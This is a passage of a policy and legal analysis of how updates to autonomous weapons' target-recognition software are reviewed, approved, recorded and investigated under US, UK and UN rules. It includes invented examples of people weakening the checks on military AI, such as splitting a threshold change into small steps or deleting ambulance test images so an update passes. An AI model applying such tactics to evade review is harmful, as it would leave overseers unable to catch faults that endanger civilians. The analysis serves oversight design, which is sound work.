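The 2012 version had a similar waiver but expressly kept the requirement for a legal review. The 2023 version does not repeat that limit, but it lets the deputy secretary waive only the rules on senior approval. A separate paragraph still requires the services to conduct legal reviews when they buy or modify these weapons, and the testing rules are also in another section. A waiver therefore probably means only that the three officials no longer have to verify that the lawyers and testers have finished. That still removes a useful check, because people are most likely to skip steps when they are in a hurry.

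### The June memorandum and the April targeting doctrine

President Trump ordered the directive's update in a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, which he signed on 5 June 2026. The memorandum told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI faster. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump signs memo putting 'most advanced AI' into military hands* that the memorandum also bars suppliers from disabling deployed models without approval.

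Under this rule, commanders using a system like Maven no longer have to worry that a supplier will switch off a language model during an operation or withdraw the older version needed for a rollback. But the rule may increase another risk, because the supplier knows its model best and may be the first to find a dangerous fault. If the supplier cannot disable the model itself, someone in government has to be ready to receive the warning and act at once. A ban on disabling models also does not, by itself, prevent a supplier from updating them, and an update can change a system's answers as much as a replacement can.

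*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, is the source for the new directive's 90-day deadline. It mainly covers the Pentagon's revised doctrine on joint targeting, which sets out how American forces decide what to attack. The Pentagon approved the revision in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg's journalists saw the document, but the latest public edition dates from 2018, although the Pentagon also revised the doctrine in September 2024. A new directive on autonomy could likewise exist without outsiders knowing.

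A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", where a person initiates each action. It anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, and suggests that the speed of future wars may require fully autonomous ones. Elsewhere the document warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight. It acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and says clear ethical guidelines are needed, but does not provide any. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a person is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously.

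The chapter describes a possible future and does not approve any weapon, but a move from human initiation to human monitoring could be a larger change than any retraining. It would remove the words "Only after an operator confirms" from the imaginary munition's table. The munition could then select and attack targets by itself, so the 2023 directive would class it as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. If troops used it to hunt tanks, it would need senior review. If software only started planning an attack and a person still approved every target, the directive might not apply at all.

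The doctrine also describes using AI to confirm information by comparing several sources, which could reduce errors in target data. Targeting experts told Bloomberg that software might automatically check entries against public maps and refer anything odd to a person. Such a check might have flagged the Minab target for review. It would need its own regression tests, because an update that made it miss schools would be hard to notice.

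The American rules may change further. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that a Senate committee had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, though a committee vote does not by itself make law. Defence Secretary Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare in September, according to KJZZ. That month he also signed a memorandum barring the services from repeating a counter-drone weapon's safety review unless a material change creates new risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.

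### British policy and international texts

Britain's JSP 936, a 2024 Ministry of Defence policy on dependable AI, has a wider scope than the American directive. It applies to AI throughout British defence, including programs that rank targets but are not part of a weapon.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. The declaration, which is not legally binding, calls on states to make sure, for example through monitoring, that self-learning or continuously updating systems have not lost critical safety features. Its wording closely resembles the American directive's, and in both it is unclear whether recognising an ambulance counts as a safety feature.

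Negotiators at the United Nations have considered stricter limits on autonomous weapons in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The group's draft *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) contained two provisions that bear on changed criteria. One would have had states make a weapon's effects predictable and controllable, partly by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. The other would have prevented a weapon from significantly modifying its own mission parameters, including through real-time machine learning, without human intervention.

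The second provision would have stopped a munition from rewriting its own target profile in flight, but a programmer could still have retrained it, because a person would have made the change. The limits on target types and each state's own approval rules would therefore have been the main constraints on developers' updates. The word "significantly" also leaves unclear how the provision would have treated small adjustments with large effects.

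The expert group replaced that draft with a final report in September 2026. In a working paper the month before, the ICRC (2026) had urged states to preserve the group's definition of these weapons. The final report contains a definition and affirms that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). But Russia, the United States and other states insisted on changes that weakened the text, which no longer refers to design and development, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

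Those cuts matter for updates because developers retrain a recogniser during design and development, regression tests measure its reliability, and traceability lets investigators find out which version was used in an attack. A state could still require all of this in its own rules, but the international text would give other states less reason to expect it. Human Rights Watch campaigns for a treaty, so it has an interest in how people see the result, though it considers the final report a sufficient basis for negotiations.

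States also disagree about what the remaining words require. Türkiye said that references to control and human judgement create no new legal standards and do not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use, according to a United Nations transcript. On that reading, a state could comply even if nobody monitored a recently updated munition while it searched for targets.

At a review conference that ended on 21 November 2026, the convention's members gave an expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, which the ICRC called a missed opportunity. A month earlier, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call to negotiate an instrument. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief,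 said a binding agreement was still possible. Any binding agreement the group recommends in 2028 would bind only the states that choose to join.

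## How much review each kind of change should get

Under American rules, some changes, such as a new class of target, require a new decision by senior officials, but the service that owns the weapon first judges whether an update is one of them. The four main views on review are that officials should fully review every change to target selection, match the review to the change's effects, approve a limited range of changes in advance, or let commanders and lawyers near the fighting approve updates quickly.

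### Full review of every change

The ICRC comes closest to the view that every change should get the same scrutiny, since it wants a new legal review after any change in how an autonomous weapon selects or engages targets. People are bad at guessing which updates are minor, and an update accurately described as a "small adjustment" can do great harm, as happened with Nguyen and colleagues' drone detector. If every change gets the same scrutiny, developers also have no reason to understate the size of an update.

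Requiring a full review of every update can create more work than reviewers can handle. Suppose a full review occupies one team for ten working days and developers submit an update every week. After 26 weeks the team has finished 13 reviews, and another 13 updates are waiting. An overloaded team may start to skim, so that updates recorded as fully reviewed have had only a weak check. The backlog also delays repairs. If a recogniser has begun to label ambulances as troop carriers, the correction has to wait for a full review, even though the rule is meant to protect ambulances.

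Supporters can reply that developers could combine two weeks of changes into one release instead of releasing an update every week. The same team could then keep up, and a commander could always go back to an earlier approved version without waiting. That would work well in peacetime, and for weapons whose targets seldom change. In a war, however, each new disguise could work for a month, because a finished update might wait two weeks for the next release and two more for the review. Combined releases also make it harder to find which change caused a regression.

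### Review graded by effect

The main attraction of graded review is that lawyers can spend ten days on whether a munition should attack lorries at all, instead of on a small threshold change. The grade has to depend on how a change affects the engagement set, because changing one number can add more objects to that set than months of programming.

The table below applies the idea to the tank-finding munition, which officials in this example approved for open desert with a threshold of 0.80. The approvers and deadlines are invented for illustration. If the approvers miss a deadline, the request goes to their superiors and the old version stays in use.

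| Change | Tests before release | Who approves | Time limit for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within tested bounds: threshold moved between 0.75 and 0.85 | Check of results already on file for the new setting; trial on known objects | Unit commander, who records the change and informs the test team | 1 hour |
| Same class: retraining to find tanks under tyres | Old and new versions compared on the whole test file and on recent images, with strict limits for ambulances, buses and lorries | A tester from outside the development team and a lawyer at theatre headquarters, both of whom must agree | 72 hours |
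| New class of objects: supply lorries added | All of the above, plus many new images of civilian lorries, attempts to fool the recogniser, and a field trial with working crews | Central legal office, then the officials who conduct senior review | 60 days |
| Persons: soldiers near the tanks added | All of the above, plus tests on surrendering and wounded soldiers, medics and civilians, and a new look at the warhead | The same lawyers and officials, then the defence secretary in person | None |

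The commander can move the threshold within an hour only because testers have already run this version at several settings between 0.75 and 0.85. If the unit moves to a town or receives a retrained model, those results no longer apply and the commander loses that permission. The last row has no deadline because nobody should feel rushed into letting a machine select people as targets. Reviewers may well refuse such a change, as the ICRC thinks they should.

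Graded review seems circular, because the grade depends on a change's effects, which nobody knows until the change is tested. One solution is to run the same automated comparison on every update before anyone assigns a grade. A computer can put thousands of stored images through two recognisers fairly quickly, whereas field trials, labelling and legal analysis take people days or weeks. The grade would then determine only how much human work follows, since every update would already have been tested. If retraining for tyres raised the error rate on ambulances from 1 to 6 per cent, the update would move from the second row to the third.

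However, the comparison can detect harm only to the kinds of objects in the test file, so an update that endangers tractors will get too low a grade if the file contains no tractors.

### Assigning grades and preventing splitting

Developers know most about a change, but they want to release it, and the commander who asked for it may want that even more. It would be safer if developers proposed a grade and someone outside the programme made the decision. McKee and Colclough, in their Lieber Institute article on legal reviews in the field, suggest that software with AI-enabled criteria could screen and prioritise the reviews. Such software might mark a dangerous update as routine, so people would need to check a random sample of the changes graded low.

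Auditors could recheck a random sample of the low-graded changes. Suppose a team wrongly gives ten changes a low grade in one year. If auditors recheck one low-graded change in ten, they have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one of the mistakes. If they recheck one in five, the chance is 89 per cent.

A team can also avoid a high grade, perhaps unintentionally, by splitting a large change into small ones. An operator who wants a threshold of 0.50 could lower it from 0.80 in six steps of 0.05. A rule that limits the size of each step would allow all six. The fixed range in the table stops the operator at the second step, because 0.70 is below 0.75.

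Retraining needs a similar limit. Officials could cap the total increase in errors since the last fully reviewed version. Suppose the error rate on ambulances may rise by at most 1 percentage point, and each update adds 0.4 points. The third update takes the total to 1.2 points and so requires a full review. Testers would struggle to measure such small changes, since 0.4 points is only about one image in a file of 300 ambulances. They would need a much larger file to enforce the limit reliably. As a backstop, every approval could expire after six months, which would give reviewers another chance to catch a slow decline that the tests had missed.

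Splitting can also happen between teams. One team may lower the threshold while another retrains the model and a third extends the munition's search area. Each change could qualify for a low grade by itself, so testers should examine and grade the exact combination that a unit will use.

### Advance approval of a range of changes

Officials could decide in advance which updates they would accept, instead of grading each one when it arrives. The FDA already does this with predetermined change control plans, in which manufacturers of medical AI describe future updates when they first apply for approval. The FDA explained the plans in a January 2025 webinar and kept their three parts in its August 2025 guidance.

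The first part of the plan describes the changes, which must be specific and few enough to check and must generally keep the device within its intended use. The manufacturer states whether each change will be made automatically or manually, and whether it will reach every device or only some. The plan should also give the frequency of updates, according to an alert by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025).

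The second part is the protocol for making the changes. It covers data, retraining, testing and how updates reach users, and it sets the acceptance criteria in advance. The third part assesses the benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others. The manufacturer must compare each modified version with the device as it was before any of the changes, which makes gradual decline harder to overlook.

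One of the FDA's examples is an imaging system that highlights possible cancers during an examination. Under its plan, the manufacturer can retrain the software to work faster as long as sensitivity (the share of cancers it finds) and specificity (the share of harmless spots it leaves unmarked) stay above set levels. A version that processed images 20 per cent faster with equivalent accuracy needed no new application, but using the system with a different dose of the accompanying drug did, because the plan included nothing about doses.

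For the munition, officials might approve retraining on tanks under any visual disguise, in open desert only. The plan would name the test file and set strict error limits for ambulances, buses and lorries. Developers could then release the tyre update as soon as it passed, but they could not add supply lorries as targets under the same plan. Officials would also set the limits before anyone was dying for lack of an update, and before anyone knew which candidate version the limits would exclude.

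However, the comparison with medicine fails in several ways. An enemy disguises itself in response to the detector and a tumour does not, so a test file of last year's patients will usually stay useful for longer than one of last year's tanks. Doctors can often learn from a biopsy whether the software was right, while a strike may destroy the evidence. The FDA is independent of the companies it regulates, whereas a defence ministry usually approves its own weapons.

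The FDA also recommends that a device's label and the public summary of its approval describe the plan, and that the label list later updates. An army that published its planned updates, however, would tell the enemy which disguises still worked. Finally, patients who risk a wrong result may also benefit from a better device, but a family in a lorry that the munition mistakes for a tank gains nothing from the update.

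Supporters could answer most of these points with a narrower plan. It might expire after three months, require recent images from the field for each update, and have people outside the programme run the tests. The army could tell its crews about each new version without telling the public. A military plan would also have to be binding once officials approved it. The medical guidance is non-binding and the plans are optional, but a company that goes beyond its plan still has to answer to the regulator. An army that approved its own plan could interpret it loosely. Even a narrow plan cannot set an error limit for a kind of object that its writers did not think of.

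### Fast approval close to the fighting

The war in Ukraine is the main evidence that slow approval can be harmful. Battlefield technology there changes every few months, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*, and the Ukrainian military considers faster innovation crucial for survival. David Petraeus, a former CIA director, says Ukrainian systems get new software in less than a week and new hardware every few weeks. Dagens' *Ukraine’s drone surge hits Russian forces and oil industry hard* repeats his figures but does not explain what the updates change. Many may improve navigation or resistance to jamming without affecting which objects the drones attack.

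The risk of a fast update depends on the drone. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes the Lupynis, an explosive drone with a computer that takes control for the last 500 metres. Dozens of Ukrainian units use it, and its maker tests it every day. If the pilot has already picked out a vehicle, a bad update can make the drone miss or drift to something nearby, but it cannot make the drone search a whole district.

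Another Ukrainian drone, the Hornet, can do more by itself. Teslova (2026) reports in *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* that it identifies and tracks targets after being launched towards a general area. An analyst at Janes said that the area can be over 100 miles away and that developers had trained the system on thousands of hours of footage of Russian military equipment. Ukraine's recent long-range attacks have targeted supply vehicles, which can look much like civilian lorries. Footage of military equipment can't be used to test how the recogniser treats a civilian lorry on the same road. A weekly update to the Hornet therefore needs more checking than one to the Lupynis, although responding to an enemy's new disguise may be just as urgent for both.

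McKee and Colclough use Ukraine to argue that the U.S. Army's central legal office is a single point of failure that cannot keep up. They suggest that a unit's own legal adviser could do a preliminary review and send the final decision up the legal chain as the weapon matures. For example, a brigade's lawyer might draft the review while soldiers experiment with a weapon, and the central office would give the final opinion after the Army had bought it. They would also give lower levels more authority during named combat operations.

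The second proposal would give some categories of review to commanders and lawyers at theatre level. In one variant, an overarching review covers the basic system and theatre-level staff review later modifications, which comes close to advance approval. Under the third proposal, a streamlined board in the central office would set priorities and speed up critical cases. All three proposals keep a lawyer involved and would change only who reviews an update and how fast.

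A brigade lawyer can answer within hours, but she cannot find a regression by reading a description of the update. She may have neither a test file nor a computer to run it on. She works beside the commander who wants the new version, and she will hear about every soldier who dies while she deliberates, but she may never hear about a family killed in a lorry 20 km away. Two brigades might also reach opposite conclusions about the same software.

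Central testers could solve part of this by giving each theatre a test package that runs overnight and lists corrections and negative flips by class. Local staff might improve the test, because they know what the local ambulances look like. Her approval could cover one unit for two weeks, like the limited releases described earlier, and the central office could overrule it. The test package would give her better evidence but would not make her more independent of her commander, so for updates that could endanger civilians, the second signature should come from someone outside the unit.

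### The counter-drone memorandum

The Pentagon has already adopted faster approval for systems that detect or stop drones. Defence Secretary Hegseth's memorandum of 28 September 2026 requires officials to treat delay in approving such a system as an operational risk. Its main purpose, according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, is to speed up the use of these systems at military bases and other sites in the United States.

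The call for faster approval responds to a real problem. The military reported 230 drone incursions over its American installations in the year to September 2024 and about 420 in roughly the same period a year later (Breaking Defense, 2026). These were sightings, not attacks, so the figures can't be used to estimate how many lives faster approval would save. Some of the delay may also come from confusion rather than caution. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found over 20 departmental documents on using counter-drone systems in the United States, some of which contradicted one another.

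The Pentagon's announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, bars a service from repeating a safety review of a system in the same configuration and for the same use unless "a material change creates a new risk". This is sensible when two bases buy identical equipment. For software updates, the rule's effect depends on terms the announcement does not define. If "configuration" includes the version of the recogniser, retraining creates a new configuration and the ban does not apply. If it means only the hardware, the service has to decide whether retraining is a material change that creates a new risk.

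The phrase "new risk" could exclude the faults that regression tests find. Suppose an update makes a system three times as likely to mistake a small helicopter for a drone. The old version sometimes made the same mistake, so a manager could argue that the update had increased an existing risk without creating a new one. Adding the words "or increases an existing one" would close this gap.

Under the memorandum, legal reviews of these weapons should generally take no more than ten days after the lawyers receive the necessary information. This gives the lawyers some leverage, because they can insist that the necessary information includes a comparison of the old and new versions, and that the ten days start when it arrives. But the memorandum also exempts non-weapon systems, such as passive sensors, from extensive legal review, according to ExecutiveGov. A passive sensor may contain the recogniser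 that classifies objects in the sky as drones, and updating that recogniser could change what a separate weapon shoots at.

Officials must also use another service's approvals and test results to speed up a decision for commanders who face the same threat. But the same drone can threaten both a remote desert base and a base beside a busy airport, where the system could confuse many more aircraft with it. If tests show low or manageable risk, officials can give temporary or conditional approval while the paperwork continues. An official who refuses a request must send a signed explanation to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon-led body that coordinates defences against drones. No such requirement for approvals appears in the published accounts, so refusing a request takes more effort than approving it.

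Hegseth issued a corrected copy dated November 5. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it removed references to a deputy general counsel who was to help with legal support and a fielding review. Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser. A footnote describes the correction as removing the language about the deputy, which suggests that the material-change rule and the ten-day limit still stand. But the change means that the lawyer who forwards the reviews is inside a body whose job is to get counter-drone systems into use.

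The memorandum leaves the rules for operating these weapons unchanged and does not authorise anyone to break the law or compromise public safety. Federal agencies also reached a separate agreement, described in *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety* (Vincent, 2026). Copying the memorandum for weapons that target vehicles would still be a mistake, because most vehicles have people inside. A counter-drone system that picks the wrong object will often destroy an unmanned aircraft, though Patriot's record shows that it might instead destroy a crewed one.

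### Predictability and the cost of delay

Supporters of all four positions could agree that both ambulances and soldiers deserve protection. They disagree mainly about how well anyone can predict a change's effects and how much harm a delay does. An invented example shows how much depends on these two estimates.

Suppose disguised tanks kill two soldiers a day whom the updated munition would have saved, and a faulty update would kill 40 civilians before anyone withdrew it. Twenty soldiers would die during a ten-day review, so the review would save lives overall only if it lowered the chance of releasing a faulty version by more than 50 percentage points, which is a lot to expect of any review. Two soldiers would die during a one-day comparison, which would have to lower the chance by more than 5 points. If a faulty version would kill 400 civilians, the thresholds fall to 5 points for the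 ten-day review and half a point for the one-day comparison. The law does not let commanders simply exchange soldiers' lives for civilians' in this way, so this calculation cannot determine whether to release an update. But it explains why people who expect rare but very large mistakes want long reviews, and why a quick test is easier to defend than none.

The harm from delay also depends on what commanders can do while they wait. If artillery or human analysts can deal with most of the disguised tanks, the delay may lead to far fewer than two deaths a day, but if the munition is the only defence, it could lead to more. In either case, the estimate should include only the deaths the update would have prevented, because the tanks would still do some harm with the update in place.

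As earlier examples showed, testers can predict the effects of editing a rule or moving a threshold much better than the effects of retraining. Fast approval within fixed bounds is therefore easiest to justify for rules and thresholds, as long as the system is used in the same setting. The case for an outside reviewer is strongest for retraining, even when the system still targets only tanks.

Armed forces could replace some of this guesswork with records. Before each release, reviewers could write down how they expect errors on each class to change. A month later, staff could check the prediction against a sample of field images. If 50 updates in a row brought no serious surprises, and those updates were typical, the true rate of serious surprises would probably be below 6 per cent.

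Records of delay would also help. Hegseth's corrected memorandum already requires officials to report every delay or denial of a counter-drone request as a "risk of inaction". These reports would be more useful if officials also recorded what happened while the commander waited, including when nothing went wrong or when the extra days exposed a fault.

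## Records, outside oversight and responsibility for wrongful attacks

Suppose an army releases the update that enables its munition to find tanks covered with tyres. Ten days later, one of these munitions hits an ambulance and kills three people. Investigators have to establish whether the update caused the attack and whether anyone could have prevented it. They can do so only if people saved the right records before the attack.

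### What investigators need

| Record | Invented entry | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Version and threshold | Version 8; threshold lowered from 0.80 to 0.70 | Whether the unit used what officials had approved |
| Sensor data | Raw images from the last 30 seconds of flight | Whether a person could have recognised the ambulance |
| Training data | 2,000 new pictures of tanks, none of ambulances | Why the model's scores may have changed |
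| Test results | Errors on ambulances up from 1 to 6 per cent | Who could have known about the danger |
| Author and approver | Names, times and reasons for the last change | Who decided to release it |
| Operator's display | A map symbol marked "tank", with no picture | Whether the operator had a chance to notice the mistake |

Pentagon guidance already recommends some of these records. Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, a checklist for Responsible AI projects, includes questions about where a team's data came from, who labelled it and how it was altered. Another item is a table linking each model version to its test results.

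In a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) suggest going further. They mention an electronic paper trail for decisions, and on-board recorders that save sensor input, communications and the system's own decisions. A small munition destroys most of what it carries, so it would have to send its images back before impact, which it can't do if the enemy is jamming its radio.

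### Replaying the attack on both versions

Suppose the munition's last message identified an ambulance as "tank, 0.78". This shows that the recogniser made a mistake, but not that the update caused it. The old version might have made the same mistake, or there might have been mud on the camera. To find out, investigators can run the saved images through both versions at both thresholds. In this example, the old version gives the ambulance a score of 0.66.

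| | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, score 0.66 | No attack | No attack |
| New model, score 0.78 | No attack | Attack |

Neither change alone would have caused the attack, so the team that retrained the model and the person who lowered the threshold could each truthfully say that their own change was harmless by itself. If the old model had scored the ambulance at 0.74, lowering the threshold would have caused the attack even without the retraining.

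A replay needs the exact images the munition used. The Department of Defense's guide to testing AI-enabled systems, the *TE of AIES Guidebook* (2025), warns that models can be sensitive to small changes in their input. A compressed copy of the video might therefore score 0.69 instead of 0.78, and the replay would wrongly suggest that the new version would not have attacked. Investigators can guard against this by first checking that the new version reproduces the logged score.

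Even a perfect replay leaves some uncertainty. The old version might have steered the munition along another road, where it would not have detected the ambulance. With a language model, investigators have to run the replay many times. If the old version left a clinic out of its summary in 5 of 100 runs and the new one did so in 30, the update made the omission six times as likely, but the old version could still have produced it.

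Investigators could approximate a rerun of the operator's decision by showing the saved display to other trained operators, mixed in with routine cases so that none of them knows which one ended badly. If 18 out of 20 approve the attack, the display is probably more to blame than the original operator.

Investigators should also replay the unit's other recent attacks, because the same update may have mislabeled other vehicles. This could uncover unreported mistakes.

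### The September 2026 software instruction

*Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), a Pentagon instruction in force since 8 September 2026, requires some of this record-keeping. It covers all software of the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) except research and prototypes that have not yet moved into acquisition or use.

Under the instruction, software teams must keep a record of the models, versions and significant datasets "used to generate or test software". The record goes into a package of evidence so that others can assess the software's risks and trace its AI-driven parts.

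How far this helps with a targeting model depends on how those words are read. They plainly cover a coding assistant that writes part of a munition's software, and the pictures that testers use to check that software. They may not cover a tank recogniser, because it is part of the finished software rather than a tool for making it. However, the stated aim of tracing AI-driven parts supports a broader reading, in which the recogniser's training pictures count as data used to "generate" it. The department could settle this by adding "or included in". It should also explain "significant", since a file of 300 ambulance pictures is a tiny part of the whole training set but may matter most after an attack.

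The instruction also requires software to come with a verifiable history of how developers built it and who has handled it since, which could help investigators prove which build was on the munition. But an operator who lowers a threshold at the console does not create a new build, and the procedures do not specifically require anyone to record thresholds, changes to target lists or what an operator saw.

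The instruction also requires performance benchmarks for every AI-enabled capability, which staff must check before deployment and keep monitoring in use. It doesn't require anyone to compare the old and new versions case by case, so the update that harmed ambulances could still have met a benchmark for overall accuracy.

Records may also be deleted too soon. The department's organisations must manage the records their software creates according to approved schedules, even after the software is retired. If a schedule let staff delete sensor images after 30 days, a family that complained on day 40 would be too late. Once someone complains or suspects a mistake, staff should stop deleting any records of that attack. Organisations can also apply for exceptions to the instruction, so an investigator would need to know whether one had been granted for the munition.

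### What the law requires of each person

To convict someone of a war crime, a prosecutor must prove a serious violation of the law of armed conflict, the person's conduct, a guilty state of mind and a recognised form of participation. Additional Protocol I requires the person to have acted wilfully. States disagree about whether that includes recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious risk without good reason. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge. It treats people as intending a result if they know it will happen in the ordinary course of events.

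Even if a regression test had shown the rise in errors on ambulances from 1 to 6 per cent before the release, the developer who trained the model would be very hard to convict. The Rome Statute covers people who help with a crime, including by supplying the means, but only if they act for the purpose of facilitating it. Boulanin and colleagues report another objection, that developers may work outside any armed conflict. This objection is weaker for updates, because a developer who retrains a munition between two battles is working during the war.

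Failing to run a regression test would show that the developer was careless, not that they intended harm. Deleting the ambulance pictures so that the update passed would be much worse, because it suggests that the developer knew of the danger. The Pentagon's instruction makes developers "fully accountable" for code that AI generates or modifies. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, takes this to mean that staff could face consequences if things go badly. But the instruction is an internal rule, so it can't make carelessness a war crime.

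The same criminal standards apply to the tester. A tester who skipped the comparison has neglected a duty, and one who faked the results has probably committed an offence under national law. A tester who honestly reported the 6 per cent has fulfilled that duty, and the report becomes evidence of what its readers knew.

Of the people who read the test results, the official who approves the update is the most likely to face questions. Additional Protocol I requires people who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions, and experts disagree about whether this duty also applies to design and procurement. If it does, an official who approves the update without acting on the test results could violate it. A failure to take precautions is not clearly a war crime under the treaties on armed conflict, but under the Rome Statute it may form part of the crime of intentionally attacking civilians.

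Recklessness is a more convincing accusation against the official than knowledge that the munition would hit an ambulance, because the official could see that the risk had risen sixfold and had the old version available. A prosecutor could still argue that the official knew. If munitions with the new version encounter 50 ambulances during the war, and each ambulance has an independent 6 per cent chance of being misclassified, the chance of at least one such mistake is 95 per cent, and the prosecutor could argue that this is close enough to certainty to count as knowledge. But with the old version's 1 per cent error rate the chance is already about 40 per cent, and in a long enough war almost any weapon will hit some civilians by mistake. A court that accepted the argument without limits could treat every approval of a weapon as a crime.

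A commander can be responsible for deciding on the attack, or under the doctrine of command responsibility. If the commander read the test report and still sent the munition along a road to a hospital, that would be strong evidence of recklessness. A report the commander never received would prove little about what the commander knew. Command responsibility applies when commanders failed to act although they knew or should have known that people under their effective control were committing crimes. A munition is not a subordinate in this sense, so a prosecutor would normally first have to prove that a human subordinate committed a crime. A report that the commander could easily have requested would help to show what the commander should have known about that person's plans.

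The operator usually has the least information. If the display showed only a map symbol, a missing test helps the operator's defence, because nobody had given the operator a reason to distrust the recogniser. But if the display showed a red cross on the vehicle and there was time to abort, the attack could be deliberate, whatever the recogniser's score.

State responsibility does not require proof of a guilty mind. A state is responsible when its agents break its international obligations, including by failing to do something those obligations require. According to Boulanin and colleagues, the United States has taken the view that a state is responsible for individuals' violations that result from inadequate supervision or training.

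The state might reply that the attack was an unforeseeable accident and so broke no rule. It might also admit a violation but plead *force majeure*, an unforeseen event beyond its control. That plea fails if the state's own conduct helped to cause the situation or if the state had accepted the risk. Ignoring the results of a regression test would seriously weaken either defence. Failing to run one would weaken them too, because a state can be responsible for effects that its agents could reasonably have foreseen but did not, and an error that an overnight test would have found is hard to call unforeseeable.

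An individual who fears prosecution may therefore be safer not running the test, since there is then no failed result to explain. The state benefits much less from not knowing, so it has a good reason to make testing compulsory.

### Whether a responsibility gap remains

Some states and campaign groups, including Human Rights Watch in 2015, have warned of an accountability gap. This is the risk that nobody answers for a wrongful attack with an autonomous weapon because investigators cannot properly trace it to anyone.

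The ambulance case shows how a gap in responsibility could arise without anyone lying. Suppose the tester knows the error rate but not where the munition will fly. The commander knows that ambulances use the road but doesn't know the error rate, and the operator knows neither. Together they know enough to prevent the attack, but no one person does, so none of them has the state of mind that a war crime requires.

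Better records can close part of this gap. If commanders had to sign a one-page summary of each new version's regressions before using that version, the commander in the example would have known both facts. Boulanin and colleagues see a risk that commanders will blame reckless decisions on supposed technical faults, and replay makes this harder to do. Replay can also help reveal tampering, such as an enemy feeding the system false data.

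Autonomy probably didn't create the gap, as sceptics can point out, but it may increase the number of deaths that go unpunished. Criminal law already lets most careless mistakes in war go unpunished, and the planners who reportedly relied on an old record at Minab hit a school without an autonomous weapon. With an autonomous weapon, people set the target profile and search area in advance, so when civilians die, the cause is more likely to be a missed precaution than a deliberate attack. Some countries have not made the relevant Rome Statute crime part of their own law, and Boulanin and colleagues point out that these countries may have no basis for prosecuting such failures.

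One proposed remedy is to interpret "wilful" as including recklessness. This would cover the official who ignored the failed test, and supporters expect it to deter people from taking such risks. It would not cover an official who never ordered a test and did not realise there was a danger. Including negligence would cover that official too, but officials who feared prison for an honest misjudgement might refuse urgent updates that soldiers need. Armed forces can also discipline people for careless work without calling it a war crime, though this depends on their willingness to investigate themselves.

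Another proposal, which the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof calls "war torts", would make states pay for certain harm from autonomous weapons even if nobody was at fault. For example, the family of an ambulance driver killed in an attack would not have to obtain a secret test report or prove what an official was thinking. Supporters argue that states would then use such weapons only in controlled surroundings. But states would first have to accept the liability, and the family would still need evidence of which state's munition killed the driver. Payment also would not satisfy people who think that somebody should be punished.

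The gap in criminal liability is mainly limited to people who were careless without knowing how dangerous the weapon had become. Existing rules on state responsibility already cover many of these cases, and the larger difficulty is enforcing those rules. Victims' families usually depend on a government to press their claim, as Canada did against Iran over Flight PS752.

### Reporting to Congress

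Outside bodies can look for problems before an attack leads to a legal case. The US Congress has given the Pentagon three reporting duties on autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the defence secretary must notify the defence committees of any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days and explain the reasons for it. Each year until the end of 2029, the secretary must also report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Under the defence act for fiscal 2026, the department must notify Congress when it waives senior review.

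The same act added legal reviews to the yearly report, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Lawfare concludes that the change lets Congress see some of the department's legal analysis. After an update, legislators could therefore ask which version the lawyers had reviewed.

The update that harmed ambulances could still go unreported under all three duties. It changes no policy, and it needs no waiver if the service decides that an earlier approval covers it. The yearly report might mention the munition but not version 8. Decision-support systems like Maven are even less visible to outside overseers.

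The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* says that Congress has not legislated on the department's use of AI models or their reliability. That may be slightly too strong, because the Institute for Law & AI lists a framework for assessing and overseeing AI models among the provisions of the fiscal 2026 act.

The Senate committee's version of the fiscal 2027 defence bill would require systems to keep records of "target selection data and logic", the Arms Control Association reports. It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and write the directive's review process into law. Much of this text comes from the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed.

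Saving the logic of a written rule is easy. The nearest equivalent for a trained recogniser is a copy of the exact model and its input, which are also needed for a replay. The near-miss repository may be just as useful. If an operator aborts an attack on an ambulance at the last moment, nobody dies and no one has a legal claim, but the fault is the same as if the attack had gone ahead.

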